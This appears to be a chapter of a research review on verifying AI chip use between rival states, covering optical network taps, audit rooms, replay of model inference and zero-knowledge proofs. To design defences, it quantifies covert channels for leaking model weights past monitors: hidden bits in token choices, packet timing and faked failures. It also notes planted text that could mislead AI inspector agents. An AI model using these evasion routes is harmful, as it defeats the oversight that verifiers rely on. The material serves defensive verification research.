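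Aarne and Petrie propose inviting outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the supervised production process, and rewarding those who succeed. This test would provide better evidence than either side has now.

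## Network taps that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a shared processor by letting each side monitor the other's processors through optical fibre. Their *Secure Gateway Device* sits where a data centre's cables connect to the outside network. It hashes all traffic in both directions, and the hashes serve as commitments that the verifier can later challenge.

A *network tap* is a device that copies the data on a cable. Taps are already common. Cankaya mentions that the German stock exchange uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to record and timestamp its traffic, and that telecommunications companies use them for lawful wiretaps. In both cases one party controls the tap, but a treaty needs a tap that works when the two parties suspect each other. An earlier setup, which Cankaya recalls in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, still required both sides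 to trust the tap on the prover's servers.

### Why the tap sits at the boundary

A prover could train a forbidden model inside a monitored building, but the model is of limited use until it gets out. The network tap aims to make the results of hidden work very hard to remove and to give the verifier a complete record of traffic to compare with the prover's declaration. It does not stop such work directly, but if sampled traffic keeps matching the declared work, and that work would have kept the chips busy, the prover had little time for anything else.

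The boundary is also the cheapest place to put a tap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps there would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre, while taps on the much faster links between chips would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. Many short links inside a rack are also copper, where passive taps don't work. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, and Cankaya expects it will be at least a year before anyone could manufacture one.

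The boundary can be smaller than a building. For chips that only answer users' requests, Cankaya suggests drawing it around groups of a few hundred. The chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data over faster links, so they need a wider boundary, possibly around the entire cluster, unless the verifier has taps that can handle those links.

### A part that both sides can inspect

The design relies on an *optical splitter*, a component with no electronics. The simplest kind consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one fibre leaves through both. A splitter on a cable sends the same signal to two receivers.

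Both sides can inspect a splitter because its physical structure determines everything it can do. It has no software, memory or transistors, so it cannot pass a test and then behave differently, or respond to a secret trigger. A microscope will show anything that has been added to it. Even an electron microscope cannot give the same assurance about a processor, because of the dopant attack described in the section on FlexHEG. Cankaya wants optical parts to be easy to swap out, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at a moment's notice if it needs destructive examination.

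Splitters generally work in both directions, according to FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. A party meant only to listen could therefore send light back up the cable. To prevent this, the design adds *optical isolators*, passive parts that let light through in only one direction.

Some links, which engineers call *data diodes*, have to be strictly one-way. For these, Cankaya would also build the sending end without a receiver and the receiving end without a laser. The prover could put splitters on both sides of the isolator to detect any light travelling the wrong way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) relies on data diodes to protect AI models from theft by states, and concludes that operators could build such data centres today with proven technology.

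### The path of one packet

Data crosses a network in small chunks called packets. Each has a *header*, which contains delivery details, and a *payload*, which contains the actual data. Suppose a customer abroad sends a question to an AI model in the data centre. One packet of that question passes through five steps:

1. **Decryption.** The packet arrives encrypted, and the prover's own gateway decrypts it. The verifier doesn't need to watch this gateway, because it is on the outer side of the device, and anything leaving the chips has to pass the device first.
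2. **Cleaning.** A processor called the *warden* overwrites every header field that a sender could choose freely and might use to hide a message. It sets padding bits to zero and fills other fields, such as port numbers, with random values that the two sides have generated together. Each side gets a copy of the warden's output through a splitter and can check that it used the right values, so neither has to trust the warden.
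3. **Re-timing.** The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message. Because it sends each packet afresh, it also removes anything hidden in the light itself, for example in its polarisation. The splitters let both sides see whether it keeps to the schedule.
4. **Hashing.** The verifier's processor computes a hash over the payloads of a group of packets. It sees the prover's traffic unencrypted, so the prover has to make sure that it sends out only hashes. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy.
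5. **Release.** Before the hashes reach the verifier, they pass through a re-timer that the prover controls. It converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at times of its own. This removes any message that the verifier's processor might have hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the re-timer's output to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover has not altered the hashes.

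The cleaned packet meanwhile goes on to a chip. The model's answer returns by the same route, passing through the device before the prover's gateway encrypts it.

The hashes carry no timestamps, because someone could hide a message in the last digits of a precise time. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

The warden also has to keep connections working. A reply must reach the port that the customer's computer originally chose, so the warden keeps a table of old and new values. The table takes about 200 bytes per connection.

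Some data centres encrypt traffic all the way to the chips. In that case, the device would hash the encrypted data, and the prover would have to keep the keys so that the two sides could decrypt a sample later. The prover could hide a message in a key it chose freely, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate the keys jointly, as with the values in the headers.

### The joint coin flip

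It would be simpler for the warden to fill the header fields with predictable values. But some of these fields protect the connection, and an outsider who can guess them may be able to hijack it. The values therefore have to be random. If either side chose them alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides use a joint coin flip:

1. Each side's number generator picks a string of bits and sends the other side a commitment to it.
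2. Once both have committed, both reveal their strings.
3. They combine the strings bit by bit. The result is 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

For example, if the prover reveals 1011 and the verifier reveals 0110, the result is 1101. As long as the verifier's bits are random, each bit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the prover picked. The same is true if the prover's bits are random, whatever the verifier picked, so each side has to trust only its own generator.

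Without the commitments, the side that revealed second could look at the first string and choose its own to produce any result it liked. A side could still refuse to reveal its string, but the other side would notice.

The generators produce these values in bulk ahead of time, so no packet has to wait for one. The warden uses them in strict order, so nobody can save a convenient value for a particular packet.

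### How the prover recomputes each hash

The prover has its own copy of the traffic, so it can run the same hash function and compare the result with what the verifier's processor sent. Any given data has only one correct hash, so a processor that sends the correct hash cannot use it to send a message of its own.

The prover also needs to know which records belong to which hash. AI models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and the model gives two answers, the first 120 tokens long and the second 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover must supply both questions and both answers so that an isolated cluster can rebuild exactly those 150 packets.

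Hashing packets in larger groups leaves fewer hashes to store but more work to re-run after each challenge. With one hash for every packet, a data centre with 100,000 chips at full load would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The prover would also have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks for this traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They consider this an upper bound and expect that better data handling could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

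Very small groups would also put the prover's secrets at risk. A hash hides the data, but the verifier could guess the data, hash the guess and check for a match. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, about 200,000 guesses would be enough, because that is the size of a typical model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. To make guessing impractical, they suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

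### Does any processor need mutual trust?

Cankaya and colleagues claim that their design needs no processor that both sides trust. This appears to be correct, because each side has a way to detect misbehaviour by any processor it doesn't control:

| Processor | Who relies on it | What it might do wrong | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number generators | Each side relies on its own | Pick values that carry a message | Nothing needs to, because the other side's bits make the result random |
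| Warden | Neither side has to | Write its own values into headers | Both sides compare its output with the agreed values |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Send out something other than hashes | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer | Prover | Alter or drop hashes | The hash processor sees a copy of the re-timer's output |

However, the prover might notice a mismatched hash only after data has leaked. A typical hash is 256 bits long, the size of a strong encryption key, so a malicious hash processor could leak a stolen key by sending it in place of a single hash. To prevent this, the prover could program its re-timer to hold back each hash until its own computer had confirmed it. Even then, the hash processor could send a wrong hash on purpose. The re-timer would block it, and the resulting gap would leak one bit to the verifier. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how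 many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

The verifier's hash processor can detect when the re-timer has altered a hash, but it can only report this to the verifier through the same re-timer. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open questions. It would help if the hash processor numbered and signed its hashes, because the prover could not forge the signatures and the verifier would notice any missing hashes. But each message would need to have only one valid signature. Otherwise, the hash processor could hide data in its choice of signature, and the prover could not detect this by recomputing the hash.

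Each side still depends on its own equipment. Brotz's rule about sole control applies to the verifier's hash processor, which has to run for months or years in the prover's building. The design therefore relies on guards, cameras and inspections instead of trust in a shared chip.

### What the two sides still have to share

Four things must satisfy both sides:

- **Optical parts.** Both sides inspect random samples of the splitters and isolators.
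- **A guarded perimeter.** No data may leave the monitored area except through the device.
- **Honest installation.** A perfect splitter on the wrong cable is useless. Both sides have to confirm that every cable passes through the device and that the hash processor receives the same traffic that leaves the building. Cankaya regards the secure installation and power supply of the taps as unsolved.
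- **An agreed protocol.** The two sides have to settle which fields the warden overwrites, how many packets each hash covers and what counts as a fault. They also have to define exactly which data goes into a hash, so that both get the same result. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, from a hardware engineering firm that is developing such taps, calls this the most important open question.

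The perimeter is probably the hardest to provide. A technician who walked out with a disk would bypass the device, so Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspectors would also watch the tap cables and the outside of the building. The verifier would install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and these sensors could send the verifier only an alarm.

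Computers can also leak data through power lines or the heat they give off. Governments have standards for rooms that block such signals, but the equipment is hard to produce on the scale of a large data centre. For example, manufacturers make the best power-line filters in small numbers and mostly assemble and test them by hand. Cankaya therefore recommends cheaper enclosures and filters to weaken stray signals, together with jammers to drown them out. He thinks this could limit hidden transmissions to less than a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them.

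That limit might be acceptable for the prover's servers, because leaking a large model at that rate would take decades. It is less reassuring for the verifier's hash processor, which reads customers' unencrypted traffic and could leak something important in a few hundred bits. The hash processor would need better shielding than the servers around it, so it helps that the processor is small enough to make this practical.

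If the shielding works, a malicious hash processor can communicate only over the fibre that the prover is watching. The verifier could also try to bribe or recruit an inspector or guard. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch each other.

### How much could still leak out

Even if everything works as designed, the outgoing traffic can still carry some hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much in the worst case, and by far the largest part is in the AI model's own answers.

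When a computer repeats an AI calculation, small rounding differences can change the result slightly, so a check on the answers has to tolerate some deviation. Earlier research on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B found that this tolerance left less than 0.5% of the maximum capacity available for hidden data. That model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits:

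0.005 × 17 = 0.085 bits per token, or about 0.1.

For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second, or 40 Mbit/s.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in about 2.3 days. This assumes that all the chips run at full load, that the prover controls every answer, and that other models and checks would leave the same capacity per token. The capacity is proportional to the number of tokens, so at a tenth of full load it would be 4 Mbit/s, and the model would take 23 days.

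Reproducible computation could reduce the figure towards zero, because checks would not have to tolerate any deviation. The next section discusses how practical this is. Alternatively, the warden could add just enough noise to the model's choice of tokens to hide the rounding differences. This would add only microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds that each token takes, but nobody has shown that the answers would stay as good.

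Packet timing leaves much less capacity. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100 Gbit/s link that carries 200-byte packets, with a warden that releases them in 10-millisecond windows. The number of packets in a window could carry up to 19 bits, or 1.9 kbit/s. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more, but the warden can fix both the order and the number of packets per connection. After that, only the opening and closing of connections could carry a message, and Cankaya and colleagues don't estimate how much.

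The smallest estimate is for faked breakdowns. Meta's experience with training Llama 3 suggests one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs. If each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it could carry at most 13 bits, or about 1 kbit a day in total. To reduce this further, the verifier could look for suspicious failure rates, and the warden could add false failures that look the same from outside.

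A kilobit a day is far too little to send out a model, but it is enough for a short result. A prover might use thousands of chips for weeks on a forbidden calculation whose answer fits in a few hundred bits. Cankaya and colleagues say that guarding against this requires separate evidence of what the chips were doing, such as data from taps on the links between them. The device also limits hidden messages only on the way out. Users can write whatever they like in their questions, so the prover could hide instructions to its chips there.

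For now, the more serious gap is the capacity for hiding data in the answers. At 40 Mbit/s, a large, busy data centre could leak a forbidden model past the device within a week, so the design depends on progress in reproducible computation.

### What has been built

Nobody has yet validated the full device in hardware. The Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

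Faster versions of some parts already exist. Researchers at Rice University built a warden from a programmable network switch that could handle 100 Gbit/s, but its design assumes that one trusted party runs it. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a warden built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, but nobody has built such a warden yet.

Amodo Design has tested how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic, with a target of 400 Gbit/s. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer but fell behind on shorter ones, such as the roughly 200-byte packets produced by streaming an AI answer one token per packet. A more compact NVIDIA network processor reached only about 162 Gbit/s. Amodo Design doubts that a full server on every link would be acceptable where a verifier has to cover 10,000 links or more.

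The hash functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key. Amodo Design sees a possible advantage in this, because a prover without the key cannot forge the verifier's hashes. With the Secure Gateway Device, however, the prover has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key. These functions aren't guaranteed to stop someone with the key from finding two records with the same hash, so the prover might be able to swap one record for another. BLAKE3, the only function tested that works without a key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

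An FPGA may solve this problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function that needs no key, could process about 410 Gbit/s and use only 13% of a chip that costs about $4,000. Amodo Design plans to test an FPGA prototype but has not yet reported results.

Amodo Design's experiments with the taps are also at an early stage. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes a pilot in progress that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. According to Cankaya, the firm is also studying whether passive splitters can work on the fastest links inside a data centre. A splitter divides the light between two receivers, so each gets a weaker signal, which may be too weak to read on those links. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for network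 taps, reports that Amodo Design has rated work on new types of tap as not started.

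## Re-running sampled work in a shared audit room

A matching hash shows that the prover has not changed a record since the network tap captured it, but not where the data came from. A prover could run a forbidden model, declare its answers as the work of an approved one, and later hand over the same data that the tap hashed. To catch this, someone has to *replay* the work by running the declared model again on the recorded question and checking whether it gives the recorded answer.

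Replay requires the question, the answer and the model weights in readable form, and the prover wants to keep all three from the verifier. Most proposals therefore place replay in an *audit room*, an isolated set of computers from which only an agreed, minimal result may leave. Warhead inspections use the same idea, called an information barrier, but the computers in an audit room have to run a large AI model.

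### One request through the room

In Cankaya's system overview, the audit room is inside the prover's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters use hardware and software from different suppliers, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

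Suppose a customer asked an approved model a question in March, and in May the verifier challenges the hash that covers the answer:

1. The verifier sends the hash into the room over a one-way link. The prover monitors the link for any signal travelling the wrong way.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash and its *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file. It also supplies the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the type of chip and the software versions.
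3. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input. Each cluster reassembles the packets and checks them against the hash and the manifest.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each cluster checks the rules: whether the work was training or ordinary use, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
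6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate.
7. If they agree, the result goes out through a re-timer that the prover controls, and both sides receive a copy. When everything is in order, the message can consist of nothing but the challenged hash. Otherwise, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Nobody has to trust the manifest, because the clusters test it in step 3. It mainly helps the verifier choose which hashes to challenge. One hash can cover parts of several files, so without a manifest the verifier would have to challenge long runs of hashes and hope they contained something complete.

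Replay also has to reproduce the packets, but ordinary networking software does not always divide the same answer into packets the same way. The prover can store the original traffic or install networking software that always divides the same data identically.

Checking a model against a list is mechanical, but step 5 also requires judging what an answer was for. Cankaya suggests giving this job to *inspector agents*, AI models that read the record and return a verdict. One published protocol, Agentic Witnessing, permits only four replies: true, false, unsure and error. A dishonest prover could plant text in its data to mislead the inspector. However, as long as the prover keeps the old records, the verifier can challenge them again with better software and may catch a trick it missed two years earlier.

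### The instructor and the executor

Replaying a large model quickly takes powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to examine fully. A Chinese verifier in an American data centre might want to use NVIDIA chips for speed but have no reason to trust them. Cankaya proposes dividing each party's cluster into an *instructor*, a small, simple device that its owner trusts, and an *executor*, a fast commercial machine that nobody has to trust.

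The instructor receives the prover's question and claimed answer. It sends the question and the model to the executor, but not the answer. When the executor returns its result, the instructor compares it with the claimed answer. If the executor had the claimed answer, malicious software on it could send that answer back. Cankaya argues that without the answer, the executor can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

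This seems right for an answer that contains data chosen after the executor was built, such as a piece of a stolen model. It is less certain for a trick arranged in advance. If the prover had secretly replaced model A with model B and tampered with the executor so that it ran B whenever the instructor specified A, the results would match. The executor would need a hidden copy of B, and the other parties' executors would give different answers unless the prover had tampered with them too.

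The instructor has to compare bits, manage memory and check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. The audit room is still a design, but Cankaya thinks a configurable chip could do these tasks with logic simple enough to be mathematically proven correct. He cites the precedent of TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" checks everything that an untrusted processor sends out. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

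### Who supplies the computers and who secures the walls

Earlier proposals divided control differently. Shavit's isolated cluster consisted of chips that both sides trusted, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a "trusted neutral cluster" as an option where secure hardware features are unavailable. Under either proposal, it would still be difficult for rivals to find a chip they both trust.

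Baker and colleagues reduce this difficulty by letting the verifier secure the computers and the prover secure the room. The verifier can trust the result because its own machine produced it. The prover controls the walls, cables and doors, so it can limit what the machine sends out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* includes both this arrangement and its reverse, in which the prover recomputes the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.

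If the verifier's computers are in the prover's room, the prover cannot independently check the content of each message they send. Even a machine that may report only "pass" or "fail" can leak a bit by giving the wrong verdict. In Cankaya's room, the prover's own cluster has to reach the same verdict before anything leaves, so the verifier's machine cannot determine the message by itself.

The drawback is that either side can block a result. A prover about to be caught cheating could make its cluster disagree. This would hide the verdict, but the disagreement would still be visible, and the third party's cluster would give investigators some evidence about which machine was wrong.

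### Why the room has to leak so much less than the servers

At the prover's servers, the verifier only needs to make leaks too slow to be useful for smuggling out the results of hidden work. But in the audit room, the verifier's programmable machines handle the prover's weights, customer data and possibly training data, which a leak would give to a rival. Cankaya warns that leaking even fewer than ten bits could matter there.

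At one kilobit per second, copying a large model's weights would take centuries, but sending a 1,000-word description of a new training method, roughly 48,000 bits, would take about 48 seconds.

A malicious device could also leak data by failing on purpose, as could the hash processor in a network tap. A single failure can carry more than one bit if the device can choose which check to spoil and the verifier can see which one failed. With 3,000 checks a day, one failure can convey between 11 and 12 bits. At one failure a day, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about three weeks. Releasing one combined result a day would remove most of this capacity, but the verifier would also learn less about accidental failures.

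Cankaya estimates that the audit room could take up as little space as three server racks, so the prover could install shielding that would be impractical for a whole data centre. He would prefer a room in every monitored facility, because the data then stays on site, but each additional room is another place where a leak could occur. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would need a secure way to send its secrets to them. How to safely install and power the rival machines is also an open question.

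### Replay without letting the verifier's machines inside

The prover could avoid this danger by replaying the work on hardware that it alone trusts. No hardware in the room would then be acting for the verifier, so the verifier would not obtain the weights even if the room were badly shielded. The verifier would receive confirmation that the inputs and outputs matched the hashed traffic. It could also learn their sizes and limit the computing power available for the replay.

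If the replay runs on the prover's hardware, the verifier cannot read the program. A program declared as a chatbot might be a step in training a new model, and the replay would still reproduce the recorded output exactly. On hardware that the verifier trusts, its software can confirm that the program and weights match those on the approved list.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out using only the sizes. They call a workload *compartmentalised* if it divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing in between. Apart from its input, each computation may use only a fixed package of model weights and code that the prover committed to beforehand. Ordinary use of an AI model naturally divides this way, because one customer's conversation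 does not depend on another's. Reuter and colleagues argue that training a frontier model cannot be divided this way.

A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data, and its final result depends on all of it. The prover could try to split the run into steps no larger than a conversation, but each step would have to start from the state in which the previous one ended. For a model with a trillion parameters, that state includes the current weights and the records that the training method keeps about them, which together take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the conversation. The state would have to count as input, because it did not exist when the prover made its commitment and so is not in the fixed package.

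Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the check would fail it. The argument depends on the package staying fixed. A prover that could replace the package every hour might use each new version to carry the state forward, so the verifier would have to limit or examine the updates.

Size limits also don't show what a conversation was for. Replay on the prover's hardware might therefore enforce a ban on frontier training, but it would miss the violation that Cankaya considers hardest to catch, the use of an approved model for a forbidden task. Lucid Computing accepts a similar limit in its design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The design would divide a data centre into small groups of chips with restricted traffic, so that training a model at least ten times the size of today's largest would be too expensive. Lucid Computing presents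 this as a first phase before full replay.

### Why the same calculation can give different numbers

Replay is complicated because repeating an AI calculation often gives a different result. Computers round the result of every addition, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the *batch size*. The batch size is the number of requests that the chip processes together, and it changes constantly with customer demand.

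The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the output by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. But with one method of compressing a model to 8-bit numbers, the output changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch.

A tiny difference can still change an answer. A language model scores every possible next token, and if the top two scores are almost equal, rounding can change which is higher. The rest of the answer then follows from a different token. In an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of a large model on the same question, set to always pick the highest-scoring token, produced 80 different answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment in *DiFR* to explain why a verifier can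 rarely demand an exact match.

Any tolerance for rounding gives a dishonest prover room to hide something. The prover could hide a message in its choices between tokens with nearly equal scores, or change its software to free up capacity for secret work, and blame the mismatch on rounding. But a strict verifier might mistake an honest prover's harmless rounding for cheating. Even the clusters in the audit room could disagree with each other when nobody had cheated.

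### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates rounding but little else. It works because the randomness in an AI model's answers can be reproduced. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. The random numbers all come from a starting value called the *seed*, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same numbers.

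The verifier feeds the question and the recorded answer through the model together. This is about three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have picked. If the prover's token differs, the verifier measures how far that token's total falls below the total of its own choice. If the verifier's choice has a total of 9.31, a recorded token with a total of 9.30 could easily be the result of rounding, but one with 6.10 could not. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from runs it knows to be honest.

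The prover must not choose the seed, because it could try seeds until one produced an answer that encoded its message. The two sides could generate the seed with the joint coin flip used for network taps.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in nine set-ups, with 2,000 questions and about a million output tokens per set-up. Five set-ups were honest but differed in chips, software or how the work was divided between chips. The other four each had one fault: more heavily compressed weights, a compressed working memory, a wrong seed or slightly too much randomness.

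More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between prover and verifier. The method distinguished models with weights compressed to 4 bits from unmodified ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting working memory compressed to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The results were weaker when the verifier had to allow for different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, simple averaging could not reliably detect the small increase in randomness, and it missed a fault that made the model pick at random between its two best tokens 1% of the time. Detection was reliable when the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as the compressed working memory did, so two states using this method would have to agree which set-ups count as honest before the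 checks began.

A second version compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But it cannot show that the model chose the words, because the prover could write any text, run the model over it and record internal numbers that would pass the check. The verifier needs the version that checks the tokens to guard against hidden messages.

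*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to limit how much a prover can hide. In its scenario, an attacker controls a company's AI servers and tries to smuggle the model out in its answers. A separate server replays a random sample of the answers and flags any token that an honest server would be very unlikely to produce, even allowing for rounding differences. To stay undetected, the attacker can choose only among the remaining tokens, and there is usually just one.

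The 0.5% in the worst-case calculation for network taps comes from this work, where the team measured it with a false alarm rate below 1%. In an example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The limit assumes a trustworthy replay server, complete and tamper-proof logs, samples chosen secretly at random, and no other way for data to leave the building. A company's security team can arrange most of this itself, but rival states have to rely on the network tap and the audit room to provide it.

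### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, questions whether the tolerance is needed. He found that seemingly random variation usually comes from unrecorded conditions. When he ran the same model on the same input with the same type of chip, software, division of work and batch size, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips rented from two cloud companies.

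The exceptions came from *atomic* additions, in which several parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. He traced these to particular software for models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Switching to another routine for the same model removed the variation.

The prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes during use, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A replay under the same conditions should then match exactly, so the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

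The verifier can use different chips from the prover's. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding decision of several NVIDIA chips. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it exactly reproduced the results of four different chips for one type of block. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared, using an input of 4,000 tokens. In principle, a state could therefore use only domestically made processors to check work done on NVIDIA chips, which suits an audit room where each side trusts only its own machines.

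Imitating the original hardware is much slower than using it, but sampling keeps the work manageable. Cankaya assumes a sample of 3,200 requests, about the number needed to catch a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand, with 6,000 tokens per request and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Spread over a day, the basic arithmetic would take about three high-end server processors. Imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten, to 30 or more. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the estimate rises to about 275 processors for the basic arithmetic and at least 2,750 with the rounding imitated.

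The program is a proof of concept. It covers only NVIDIA chips and does not yet handle models that send each token through a few of many specialised parts, as most leading models do. When Cankaya ran such models repeatedly on real chips, all but one gave identical results, and he traced the exception to that model's compressed weights. The program also cannot yet imitate the secret routines that NVIDIA's software sometimes uses for short inputs on H100-generation chips.

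Another approach is to use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines Lab achieved this in 2025 but lost about 20% of the chips' output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported minimal overhead for its V4 models in 2026, and negligible overhead when they write answers. If other companies can match this, the overhead of determinism will no longer be a strong economic objection to replay.

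But the verifier may want the results to depend on the batch size. Suppose the prover declares that a chip answered eight requests at once but secretly adds a ninth. With ordinary software, the extra request can change the rounding in the other eight answers, in which case a replay with a batch of eight will not match. Software whose results don't depend on batch size would remove this evidence. The evidence is not fully reliable, though, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens.

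Replay also makes power readings more useful. Kimpson and colleagues let the verifier re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions and put the prover under the tightest restrictions they considered. The hidden work that the readings could not rule out then fell from 1.16 to 0.059 times the machine's declared capacity. Combining replay with power readings helps determine whether the chips did anything besides the declared work, which replay alone cannot show.

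### Training is harder to replay

Work on replaying training began before work on replaying inference. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model and a verifier re-runs some of the steps between them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, broadened the aim to "Proof-of-Training-Data", which is any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Shavit's training transcripts are part of the same line of work. These checks usually accept weights that only approximately match the re-run result, and a forger can try to exploit that margin.

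Exact replay could remove the margin, but Cankaya has demonstrated it only for everyday use. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and requires the chips to combine their results. Both steps can use atomic additions. Cankaya notes that developers of leading models already prefer replacements for these additions because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

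The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 10 million tokens per step. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one step takes 6 × 10^18 operations. That is about 5,000 times as much as replaying one request of 6,000 tokens, and more than replaying the whole daily sample of 3,200 requests. Each step also starts from the result of the one before, so if the prover saves the full state only once every 1,000 steps, the verifier may have to re-run 1,000 steps to check one.

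The verifier could instead check a small part of a step, such as one chip's share. It would then need hashes of the data that the chips exchange during the step. That data travels over the fast internal links, where taps are most expensive and least developed.

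## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of an audit room

Replay either exposes the prover's secrets to the verifier's machines or leaves the verifier unable to tell which program ran. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does the computation on its own machines and produces a file showing that the declared model gave the recorded answer. The verifier checks the file on its own computer and never receives the weights.

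### What the proof states

Proofs about AI models show that C(x, w) = y, where *x* is the input, *y* is the output and *w* is the prover's secret, usually the model's weights. *C* is the calculation that turns *x* and *w* into *y*. Cryptographers call it a *circuit* because it is a fixed arrangement of simple operations.

Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 5, and it multiplies each by an input and adds the results. The verifier sends the inputs 2 and 4, and the prover answers 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. A proof that the prover knows some weights that give 26 would show little, because 1 and 6 also give 26, as do 13 and 0. The prover therefore publishes a commitment to its weights beforehand and proves that the committed weights give 26. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the commercial version, in which a company publishes one commitment to its model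 and returns a proof with every answer.

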